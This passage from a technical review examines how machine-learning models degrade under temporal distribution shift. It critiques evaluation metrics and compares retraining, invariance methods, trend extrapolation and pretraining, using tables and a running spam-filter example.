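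Yao and colleagues provide another check with a mixed split, which trains models on all periods and tests them on the later ones. On five of the six tasks in their table, the mixed models recovered about 80% or more of the fall. This suggests that those falls are mostly due to stale models, though here too the mixed models may have trained on some of their test examples. The exception is hospital readmission, where the mixed model's accuracy on later data was 57%, lower than the 61% of the model trained only on the past. Yao and colleagues conclude that harder data do not explain the falls on any of the tasks, but their readmission figures suggest that harder data do explain the fall on that task.

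A model's scores can also rise while it becomes outdated. On a dataset of loan defaults, Rubachev and colleagues found that errors fell over time even though their measure of drift also changed. They suggest that the outcomes became less noisy, so the old model did better than before but worse than a newly trained one would have.

### Problems with the reference model

The ratio $g$ can mislead when the target period has few examples, because a reference model trained on only a few hundred will be poor and an old model will look good by comparison. For the satellite images, Iovine and colleagues trained a separate model on each year, and its in-distribution accuracy averaged 32%. Yao and colleagues trained a model on all images up to 2015, and it reached 54% on images from later years. Compared with a reference of about 32%, that model's ratio would be capped at 1, as though it had lost no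 accuracy. Training every model on the same number of examples would help, as would training the reference model on earlier data too.

Iovine and colleagues derive two time spans from their measurements. The "stability horizon" is the largest number of periods after which the ratio is still above a chosen threshold. They set it at 0.6 for the satellite images, so a model with 60% of the reference accuracy still counts as reliable. The "drift horizon" is meant to show when a decline becomes evident. It adds up changes in accuracy,

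$$S_h=\max\bigl(0,\;S_{h-1}+|A(t,t+h)-A(t,t)|-\epsilon\bigr)$$

starting from $S_0=0$, and ends at the first $h$ where $S_h$ exceeds a limit. The tolerance $\epsilon$ filters out small fluctuations.

This formula contains no reference model, so $S_h$ rises both when the data are harder and when the model is stale. The drift horizon therefore cannot separate these two causes, as the ratio was designed to do. Because the formula uses an absolute value, it also counts an improvement in accuracy as drift.

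Measuring the loss in percentage points also favors models that were poor from the start, since they have fewer points to lose. One method had an accuracy of 16% on satellite images from its training years and 7% on later ones, a loss of more than half. Its stability horizon was the shortest of the six methods at 1.7 years, but its drift horizon was 6.3 years, about the same as for the others.

The averages are also misleading because the tests covered at most six years ahead, and Iovine and colleagues recorded a 7 if $S_h$ never crossed the limit. For one method, eight of the ten values were 7, so its average of 6.4 shows that the measure usually detected no drift within the six years. Iovine and colleagues instead read it as drift that appears after about six years, and read the similar averages for other methods as a common limit on adaptation.

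Another approach is to divide the loss by which part of the distribution changed, as Liu and colleagues did with the census data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) writes $R_P(x)$ and $R_Q(x)$ for a model's average loss on input $x$ under the old and new $P(Y\mid X)$, and $S$ for a distribution over inputs that are common in both datasets. The change in loss is then

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_{P}[R_P]}_{\text{inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_P]}_{Y\mid X}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_{S}[R_Q]}_{\text{inputs}}$$

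This division does not show how much a new model would recover. After the concept shift in the mail stream, it would assign all 15 points to the change in $P(Y\mid X)$, including the 3 that no retraining could recover.

### Which architectures lose most

Holzinger and Colletti used their matrices to test whether some kinds of neural network degrade less over time than others. They compared 21 models on the yearbook portraits, with five training runs for each. The models included convolutional networks, which search the whole image for the same small patterns, and multilayer perceptrons, which treat the image as a plain list of pixels. Holzinger and Colletti also tested frozen encoders, which are large networks trained beforehand on other images, and trained only a small classifier added to each. The table shows five of the models. Its last two columns give the loss for models trained up to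 a particular year, and a negative loss is a gain.

| Model | Trainable parameters | In-distribution | Later years | Average loss | Loss, trained to 1944 | Loss, trained to 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 2.1 million | 93% | 79% | 13.7 | 16.8 | −5.4 |
| Small convolutional network | 94,000 | 87% | 75% | 12.3 | 15.9 | −8.5 |
| Large multilayer perceptron | 2.1 million | 85% | 73% | 12.2 | 13.3 | −7.7 |
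| Small multilayer perceptron | 98,000 | 69% | 62% | 7.1 | 7.9 | −1.5 |
| Frozen encoder (DINOv3-S) | 770 | 66% | 58% | 7.9 | 20.3 | 0.4 |

The large convolutional network lost almost twice as many points as the small perceptron. Holzinger and Colletti attribute this to the features that convolutional networks pick out, which separate men from women very well in the training years but are tied to the style of those years. As evidence, they show maps of the pixels that most affect each model's output. These pixels are concentrated around the eyes for the convolutional network and spread over the whole image for the perceptron. The maps fit the explanation but do not test it, because they do not show whether the features around the eyes were the ones that changed.

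Differences in starting accuracy offer a simpler explanation for much of the difference. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the small perceptron started only 19 points above chance, while the large convolutional network started 43 points above. The perceptron lost 37% of its advantage over guessing, and the convolutional network lost 32%. Size matters as well. The two large models have about the same number of parameters, and their average losses differ by only 1.5 points. The average losses of the two small models differ by 5.2 points, so architecture may also have some effect. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge that they did not match the families in capacity.

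They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust in later use. Their data support this if robustness means a small loss of accuracy. But the large convolutional network was also the most accurate of all 21 models on later years, and for most purposes that matters more than how much accuracy it lost.

The average loss also depends on how much weight each cutoff gets in the matrix. With 104 yearly cutoffs, the earliest model has 103 later years and the next-to-last has one, so the first half of the cutoffs supplies about three quarters of the future cells but only half of the diagonal. The earliest models had very few portraits to learn from, and those trained only on 1905 did no better than guessing on later years. Part of the apparent aging therefore comes from a shortage of early data. The frozen encoders lost less than the convolutional networks when averaged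 over all cutoffs, but the ranking reversed among models trained up to 1944, where the frozen encoders lost 21 points on average and the convolutional networks lost 17.

On Amazon reviews, the networks that process a text word by word started with some of the lowest errors, but their errors grew the most. On arXiv papers, four families of models that all used the same text representations from RoBERTa, a frozen language model, hardly differed. Their in-distribution AUCs were between 97.2% and 98.1%, and they lost between 2.7 and 3.4 points. RoBERTa dates from 2019, so even a model with a cutoff of 2005 used representations learned from much later text, which may have hidden some of the drift. One frozen encoder, DeBERTa-v3, lost the least of all models on the reviews but was among the two that lost the most on the papers, so a result for one task may not hold for another.

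### Validating on the latest data

Besides a test set, most training procedures need a validation set, which is held-out data for choosing a model's settings and deciding when to stop training. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found that training on the oldest examples and validating on the most recent ones before the cutoff can make models worse, even though this split imitates the later test.

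One study used the eight datasets of Rubachev and colleagues, kept the test sets of later data, and changed only how the earlier data were divided into training and validation sets. Dividing them at random instead of by date improved performance on the later data by 2.2% on average over 11 methods. The case against random splits concerns the choice of test data, so this result does not contradict it.

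Validating on the most recent data before the test period can hurt performance for two reasons. First, these examples usually resemble the future most closely, and validating on them keeps them out of training. In a comparison with the same validation and test sets, moving the training data up to the edge of the test period improved performance by 1.6%. Second, a validation set right next to the training data can favor settings that work a short time ahead but not further into the future. Making the gap between training and validation data more like the gap between training and test data improved performance by another 0.6%.

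Cai and Ye therefore propose training on the latest data and validating on older data that is about as far in time from the training data as the test period is. They assume that a step back in time changes the data about as much as a step forward. The average gain was again 2.2%. Results varied much less between runs than with random division, partly because the random results came from three different divisions and the others from only one.

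The gains behind these averages differ widely between datasets. TabR, which bases its predictions on similar training examples, gained 2.2% on average from the proposed division, but all of that came from two datasets, on house prices and on customers' use of discount offers. The other six together show a slight loss. A simple neural network gained 3.5%, more than half of it from the loan data, where its AUC rose from 0.47 to 0.55, still close to guessing. The finding is a good reason to compare several ways of dividing past data, but not to expect a gain on every dataset.

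Another option is to choose the settings first and then retrain on all the past data, as Yao and colleagues do. This adds the latest examples to the training data but leaves no validation data for deciding when to stop the final training run.

### How models age

A single time split gives little idea of how performance changes as a model gets older. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured this by simulating many deployments. For each one they picked a random date $t_0$, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from $dT$ days later. They did this 20,000 times, with ages $dT$ of up to half the length of the dataset, and calculated the relative error

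$$E_{rel}(dT)=\frac{MSE(t_0+dT)}{MSE(t_0)}$$

where $MSE$ is the mean squared error on test data. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled since training. By plotting the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles against $dT$, they could see how models of a given type usually age and how much their fates differ.

They applied this to four types of model and 32 datasets, and kept only combinations in which the model was fairly accurate at first. Of the 128 combinations, 91% degraded over time. They describe several patterns:

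- Some models worsened gradually, and a few stayed about as accurate for years.
- Others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. On the same weather data, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a linear model stayed accurate.
- In some cases the median error hardly changed, but the gap between the percentiles widened, so a typical model was still good while more and more individual models were not.
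- Errors also rose and fell with the seasons. A neural network trained on three months of weather data showed larger swings than one trained on a full year.

The 91% figure is less general than it seems because the datasets include 15 airports and 11 stocks, which probably share many of the same changes. The paper also sets no numerical threshold for degradation. The relative error $E_{rel}$ has no reference model for comparison, so it rises for every model if the data become steadily harder. Random start dates even out differences between easy and hard seasons, but they do not correct for this trend.

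Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to be predicted, and they argue that aging is a separate phenomenon that data drift cannot fully explain. They are right that the choice of model matters, because two models can age very differently on the same data. But if the distribution $P_t$ stayed the same, a fixed model's expected error would not depend on its age. Degradation on data that look stable is therefore better evidence of important changes that a plot of the target misses, such as a new relation between inputs and target, than of a separate aging phenomenon.

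Even slow, predictable growth can make some models inaccurate. A random forest predicts an average of values from its training data, so if a stock's price rises steadily, it will eventually exceed anything the forest can predict. A linear model can continue the trend. How fast a model's error grows over time therefore depends partly on how it extrapolates.

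## Whether a model trained on the past can be prepared for the future

A model often stays in use for months or years before anyone can update it, so its developers want it to stay accurate in periods that its training data do not cover. Researchers call this temporal generalization. Past data alone do not determine what comes next, so every method for achieving it adds an assumption. The assumption may be that some relation in the data will stay fixed, that a recent trend will continue, or that the future will bring kinds of change that are common elsewhere.

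### Relying on what has stayed the same

Suppose a spam filter can use only one of two equally common cues, a word or a link. Among emails with the word, the share of spam was 95% in 2022, 85% in 2023 and 75% in 2024. Among emails with the link, it was 80% every year. Ordinary training (ERM) on equal amounts of mail from each year picks the word, because on average 85% of emails with it were spam. A method that favors stable relations picks the link, because its share did not change. The link is the better choice if the word's share keeps falling, but the word is better if spammers return to using it.

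Several methods from domain generalization follow this idea, with periods in place of hospitals or countries. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is best in every period. GroupDRO gives extra weight to the period where the model does worst. CORAL, described earlier, only makes the features' covariances similar across periods.

CORAL's penalty doesn't use the labels, so CORAL can miss a shift or make the model worse. In the concept shift described at the start, the word appears in 30% of emails both before and after. If the word is the filter's only feature, the penalty is zero and CORAL has no effect, although the error rate more than doubles. In the label shift, the word's frequency rises from 30% to 44% because there is more spam, and the feature's variance rises from 0.21 to 0.25. CORAL can reduce this difference only by shrinking the feature,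 which the filter needs to detect spam.

Yao and colleagues apply these methods over time by treating overlapping time windows as domains, as in CORAL-T. Neighboring three-year windows share two years, which makes the domains more alike and leaves less variation to learn from.

The table shows average scores on later periods for ERM and six of the twelve methods compared with it. The scores are AUCs for hospital deaths and accuracies for the other tasks, in percent, and "-T" marks the versions with windows. LISA trains on blends of examples with the same label. Fine-tuning trains on one period after another, and SWA averages a model's weights over the course of training.

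| Method | Portraits | Satellite images | Readmission | Hospital deaths | Headlines | arXiv titles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.5 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 45.9 |
| CORAL-T | 77.5 | 49.4 | 57.3 | 78.0 | 70.1 | 42.3 |
| IRM-T | 80.5 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 35.8 |
| GroupDRO-T | 77.1 | 43.9 | 56.1 | 76.9 | 69.5 | 39.1 |
| LISA | 83.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 | 76.3 | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 82.0 | 44.3 | 62.2 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 50.3 |
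| SWA | 84.3 | 54.1 | 59.1 | 69.5 | 71.0 | 44.4 |

None of the twelve methods consistently beat ERM. CORAL-T beat it only on hospital deaths, by five points, which is within the variation of ERM's own score between runs. In Yao and colleagues' results, methods that train on the periods in order did better than invariance methods on readmission and arXiv titles, although the paper says they do worse on every task except the portraits. On the titles, fine-tuning scored more than four points above ERM and IRM-T scored ten below, so using recent data seems to have helped more there than seeking invariance.

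*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (Guo, Pfohl and colleagues, 2022) tested networks on intensive-care records from the Boston hospital. Four hours after a patient's admission, the networks predicted death within a week, a long stay, the need for a ventilator, and sepsis. For networks trained on 2008–2010, the largest loss of AUC was 0.090, for sepsis in 2017–2019. Guo and colleagues then trained networks on data from 2008–2016, using ERM and five other methods, including CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO. For some versions, they also used up to 1,500 unlabeled records from 2017–2019.

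The other methods did about as well as ERM on patients from 2017–2019, sometimes slightly better or worse. In their abstract, Guo and colleagues report differences in AUC of −0.003 to 0.050 without saying which sign means an improvement. Since they conclude that the methods failed to produce more robust models, the 0.050 is presumably a loss. The penalties selected using validation data were usually so weak that the methods hardly differed from ERM, and stronger penalties did not help.

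Invariance methods also helped little on WILDS, which includes shifts between places and other sources, so their failure on temporal shift is not evidence that it differs from other kinds of shift. Few useful relations may stay fixed, or the methods may be unable to find the ones that do. With only three training periods, as in the clinical test, a relation can easily look stable by chance.

### Continuing a trend

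A trend forecast for the word in the new example is that its share of spam will fall from 75% to 65% in 2025. The formula given earlier does this by adding $\alpha$ times the latest change to the current parameters. Even when a trend is real, the estimates contain noise, which affects how large $\alpha$ should be. If a parameter changes by $d$ every year, and each year's estimate has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error of the forecast is

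$$(1-\alpha)^2d^2+\left[(1+\alpha)^2+\alpha^2\right]\sigma^2$$

The first term is the error from following the trend too little or too far, and the second is the effect of noise. Their sum is smallest at

$$\alpha=\frac{d^2-\sigma^2}{d^2+2\sigma^2}$$

If the change is 10 points a year and the error is about 2 points, as is typical with 600 emails a year, the best $\alpha$ is 0.89. With 25 emails a year, the error is about 10 points and the best $\alpha$ is zero, so the latest estimate is the best forecast. With even fewer emails, the best $\alpha$ is negative, which is equivalent to averaging the last two years. A negative value therefore does not necessarily mean that the trend has reversed.

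Neural networks have a further problem, because different weights can produce the same predictions. For example, a network with two interchangeable units might have the weights 3 and −1 one year. The next year, a network newly trained on the same data could have the weights −1 and 3 and make identical predictions. The formula with $\alpha=1$ would continue this apparent change and give −5 and 7, which is a different model.

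*Temporal Generalization* demonstrates this with artificial data whose true coefficients follow a smooth curve. Extrapolation worked well for linear regression but poorly for a neural network. The main experiments start each period's training from the previous period's weights, which keeps successive networks closer together. They use language models of 70 million and 770 million parameters, trained on news from 2012 to 2016, and smaller models for four Wild-Time datasets. The table shows average accuracy on later periods in the Wild-Time experiments, where the researchers repeatedly updated each model.

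| Data | Latest model | ERM on all past data | Average of past models | Trend forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 92.6% | 92.1% | 87.3% | 81.8% |
| HuffPost headlines | 70.6% | 69.4% | 68.8% | 66.3% |
| arXiv titles | 47.3% | 42.8% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| Satellite images | 32.3% | 32.8% | 28.6% | 12.5% |

The trend forecast had the lowest accuracy on all four datasets. With $\alpha=0$ it would have been identical to the latest model, so its lower accuracy also reflects a poor choice of $\alpha$. At each step, $\alpha$ was set to the value that would have worked best for forecasting the present from earlier models, but that value evidently did not suit the next step.

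No other method consistently beat the latest model either. CORAL, IRM and GroupDRO did worse than ERM on all four datasets. Multiplying all of the latest model's weights by a number slightly below 1 helped a little on the news tasks and made almost no difference on the Wild-Time data.

For news summaries, the study also used future data to find the best $\alpha$ for each month. The best value fluctuated, was often below 1 and was sometimes negative. The calculation above gives such values when the change from month to month is small compared with the noise. A value between 0 and 1 still follows the trend, but less far, so these results do not rule out extrapolation. But a value that fluctuates this much is hard to choose in advance.

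### Why future data must not influence the settings

The best $\alpha$ found with future data helps explain why a forecast failed, but it can't show that forecasting works. Suppose spammers return to the word, and its share of spam rises back from 75% to 95% in 2025. With $\alpha=-2$, the trend formula predicts exactly 95%. A researcher who tries many values on mail from 2025 and reports the best one would seem to have a perfect forecast, even though nobody in 2024 had any reason to choose −2.

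The same objection applies to using the test period to decide when to stop training or which of several methods to report. Kai Nylund and colleagues had earlier reported successful extrapolation of language models, but they used unlabeled data from the future period and chose settings using labeled future data. *Temporal Generalization* attributes the difference in results to this access. In a sound test, researchers treat an earlier date as the present, choose the settings on the data that followed it, and use the final period only once, to measure the result.

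### Newer results with larger models

*Temporal Generalization* tested models of at most 770 million parameters, and most of its datasets had coarse time steps, such as years. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, go up to 8 billion parameters and choose their settings on past data. Their method, LoTiC, leaves the weights of a pretrained model unchanged and adds an update to some of its weight matrices:

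$$\Delta W(t)=B\,F_t\,A,\qquad F_t=\exp(tG)$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are the same at all times, and only the 8×8 matrix $F_t$ changes. From each period to the next, LoTiC multiplies $F_t$ by the same matrix, $\exp(G)$, so it learns only 64 numbers to describe how each update changes over time. Earlier methods forecast the whole update, which can have millions of parameters.

One test uses two interlocking crescents of points that rotate by 18° from each period to the next. The models trained on 15 periods and then classified points from the next five by crescent. LoTiC was right more than 97% of the time with each of three pretrained models, while ERM was right 76% to 82% of the time. The task suits LoTiC very well because repeated multiplication by one matrix can describe a steady rotation exactly. The 20 periods also complete a full circle, so the last test position is only 18° from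 the first training position.

Natural data are a harder test. The table shows error rates on later periods in five of the ten natural-data settings.

| Data | Pretrained model | ERM | Fine-tuning in order of time | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | DINOv2, large | 12.5% | 10.9% | 6.1% |
| HuffPost headlines | DistilBERT | 29.2% | 29.1% | 28.4% |
| HuffPost headlines | Llama 3 | 19.3% | 19.5% | 19.0% |
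| arXiv titles | DistilBERT | 54.1% | 56.9% | 51.8% |
| arXiv titles | Llama 3 | 43.5% | 41.8% | 42.6% |

LoTiC was the best of nine methods in nine of the ten settings, and fine-tuning did better in the other, arXiv titles with Llama 3. This is good evidence that a model of change over time can help on natural data, so the earlier negative result no longer holds for every method. But the gains are uneven. LoTiC halved ERM's error on the portraits, while its advantage on headlines with Llama 3 was 0.3 points, about as large as the variation between runs. The time steps are also still coarse, with only four yearly training periods for the headlines.

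The error also depends on how $F_t$ is assumed to change over time. With a smaller DINOv2 model, the error on portraits was 13.8% when $F_t$ was fixed, 12.9% when it was modeled with a recurrent network, 11.5% with a network that took the date as input, and 9.3% with the exponential formula. Training on shuffled periods would show how much of the gain depends on their order.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FreKoo++* that most methods of this kind assume smooth, incremental change and struggle when earlier patterns return. Their method compresses the model's parameters into fewer numbers and describes how these numbers change over time as a sum of terms of the form $e^{\lambda t}$. The real part of $\lambda$ determines whether a term grows or fades, and the imaginary part determines how fast it oscillates. The method can therefore represent seasonal patterns as well as trends,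 but the training data must still cover enough time to reveal the cycle.

### Learning how data usually change

A researcher can train a model on many examples of change instead of choosing one form of change. In *Drift-Resilient TabPFN*, Helli, Schnurr and colleagues (2024) trained a network on about 31 million simulated datasets. Each comes from a random causal model, in which the values of some variables determine those of others. A second random model changes the strength of some of these links between variables from period to period. The network receives labeled examples from earlier periods and predicts the labels in later ones.

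The trained network can be used on a real dataset without further training. It takes the entire table of dated examples as input and predicts the labels of new rows. In effect, it averages over the kinds of change that fit the table, weighted by how common they were in the simulations. In the spam example, the word's share of spam has fallen from 95% to 85% to 75%. If such declines continue in half of the matching simulations and stop in the other half, the network predicts 70% for 2025, midway between 65% and 75%.

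Helli and colleagues tested the network on later periods of eight artificial and ten real datasets that they had not used to develop it. On the artificial datasets, its AUC was 0.844, compared with 0.749 for the strongest rival. On the real ones, it ranked cases about as well as the strongest rival, with an AUC of 0.822 compared with 0.820, a difference well within the margin of error. Its predicted probabilities were more reliable, however, with an average error of 0.062 compared with 0.083, and its accuracy was 73.6% compared with 71.2%.

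Helli and colleagues suggest that shifts in real data are more complex and harder to extrapolate than those in the artificial datasets, and that the artificial shifts were stronger. The simulations may also leave out important kinds of change, such as a hospital's switch to new software. The method is limited to fairly small tables because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of examples.

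A simpler approach is to specify the likely patterns by hand and give the model suitable information about the date. Cai and Ye use pairs of inputs of the form

$$\sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{T}\right),\qquad \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k t}{T}\right)$$

where $t$ is the time, $T$ is the length of a year, month, week or day, and $k=1,2,\dots$ adds finer detail. With these inputs, December 31 is close to January 1. The date can also enter as a single number, to represent a lasting trend.

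On the eight datasets of Rubachev and colleagues, these inputs improved performance by an average of 0.54% over three types of neural network. Adding the date only as a number lowered performance by 0.05%, and adding the year, month, day, hour, minute and second separately lowered it by 0.39%. One likely reason is that dates and years after the training period are larger numbers than any in the training data.

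A second method, which Cai and Ye (2025) describe in *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data*, uses the date to rescale the other inputs. A salary that was high ten years ago may be average today, so the same number should count for less. In simplified form, the method replaces each input $x$ with

$$\tilde x=\gamma(t)\,x+\beta(t)$$

and learns the functions $\gamma$ and $\beta$ during training. (The full version also adjusts how skewed the input's distribution is.) This could undo the drift of the gas sensor described earlier, whose readings have the form $a_t s+b_t$, by setting $\gamma(t)=1/a_t$ and $\beta(t)=-b_t/a_t$. For future dates, however, the method has to extrapolate both functions. Sometimes an input should not be rescaled at all, for instance if a lender's rule depends on a fixed salary in dollars.

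Rescaling improved a simple neural network by 2.09% on average over the same eight datasets. TabM, which combines several networks, had the best average rank of 20 models (3.50) when used with rescaling. CatBoost, a decision-tree method that did not use dates, was second at 4.375. But the differences were small. TabM with rescaling beat CatBoost on five datasets, mostly by less than 1%, tied on one, and lost on loan defaults and weather.

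### Pretraining on broad data

Developers can also start with a model already trained on a large and varied dataset. Guo and colleagues recommend studying this approach after their disappointing results with invariance methods. The assumption is that broad data contain relations that will remain useful, including some missing from the task's older training data.

In experiments by Cai, Song and their coauthors, replacing DistilBERT (66 million parameters) with Llama 3 (8 billion) under ordinary training lowered the error on later headlines from 29.2% to 19.3%, and on arXiv titles from 54.1% to 43.5%. LoTiC improved on Llama 3 with ordinary training by only 0.3 and 0.9 points, respectively. The choice of pretrained model thus mattered far more than LoTiC's modelling of change over time. Size alone does not explain the improvement from DistilBERT to Llama 3, because Qwen3, which is about nine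 times as large as DistilBERT, did slightly worse than DistilBERT on the headlines.

Ordinary training with the pretrained DINOv2 model reached 86% to 88% accuracy on portraits from 1970 onward. The much smaller network in Wild-Time, which had no such pretraining, reached 79.5% with nearly the same split between training and test years. Earlier comparisons of frozen pretrained encoders gave mixed results, so the benefit of pretraining probably depends on the task and on how much of the model developers retrain.

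These figures do not show that pretraining slows a model's decline in performance over time. A better model may gain as much on old data as on new data, which would leave the decline unchanged. The pretrained models may also have learned from text written during or after the test period. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, while the headlines end in 2018 and the arXiv titles in 2022, so its training text may include later discussion of the same events, or even the test headlines themselves. The comparison between LoTiC and ERM is fairer, since both use the same pretrained model. A proper test of pretraining would need a model trained only on data from before the test period.

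### Regular retraining

The standard remedy is to retrain the model when new labels arrive, so any method of preparing for the future should be compared with retraining. In *Temporal Generalization*, a model trained once in January 2012 had about 30% higher perplexity on news summaries than one updated every month. (Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text.) None of the forecasting methods in the study came close to replacing these updates.

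Newer data also helped in the clinical test by Guo and colleagues. Extending the training period from 2008–2010 to 2008–2016 raised the AUC on patients from 2017–2019 by up to 0.049. Part of this gain may come from training on about three times as many patients. But networks trained only on 2017–2019 did better still, by up to 0.071, with fewer than half as many patients as the networks trained on 2008–2016. For some tasks, recent data were more useful than a larger number of older examples.

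Guo and colleagues illustrate this with 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, assuming doctors act on any predicted risk above 10%. The model trained on data from 2008–2010 misses five of the 11 cases and raises 32 false alarms. Training on data through 2016 reduces this to three missed cases and 29 false alarms. A method that also tries to match the distribution of unlabeled records from 2017–2019 misses three cases and raises 28 false alarms, so it is barely better than retraining alone.

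The best way to retrain depends on the data. In *Temporal Generalization*, updating the latest model with only the newest period's data beat training on all past data by 4.5 points on arXiv titles, but was slightly worse on satellite images. These results reflect the trade-off between fresh and plentiful data. Retraining also needs new labels, which may arrive too late after a sudden change. Self-training doesn't need them, but it works only if the change is gradual.

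Frequent retraining leaves less change for a forecast to correct. If the word's share of spam falls by 10 points a year, it falls by less than one point a month. With an error of 2 points in each monthly estimate, the best $\alpha$ for a forecast one month ahead is about −0.4, so averaging the last two months works better than continuing the trend. For a yearly update with the same error, the best value was 0.89. Forecasting a trend is therefore most useful for models that go a long time between updates, such as one built into a medical device, if the trend lasts that long.
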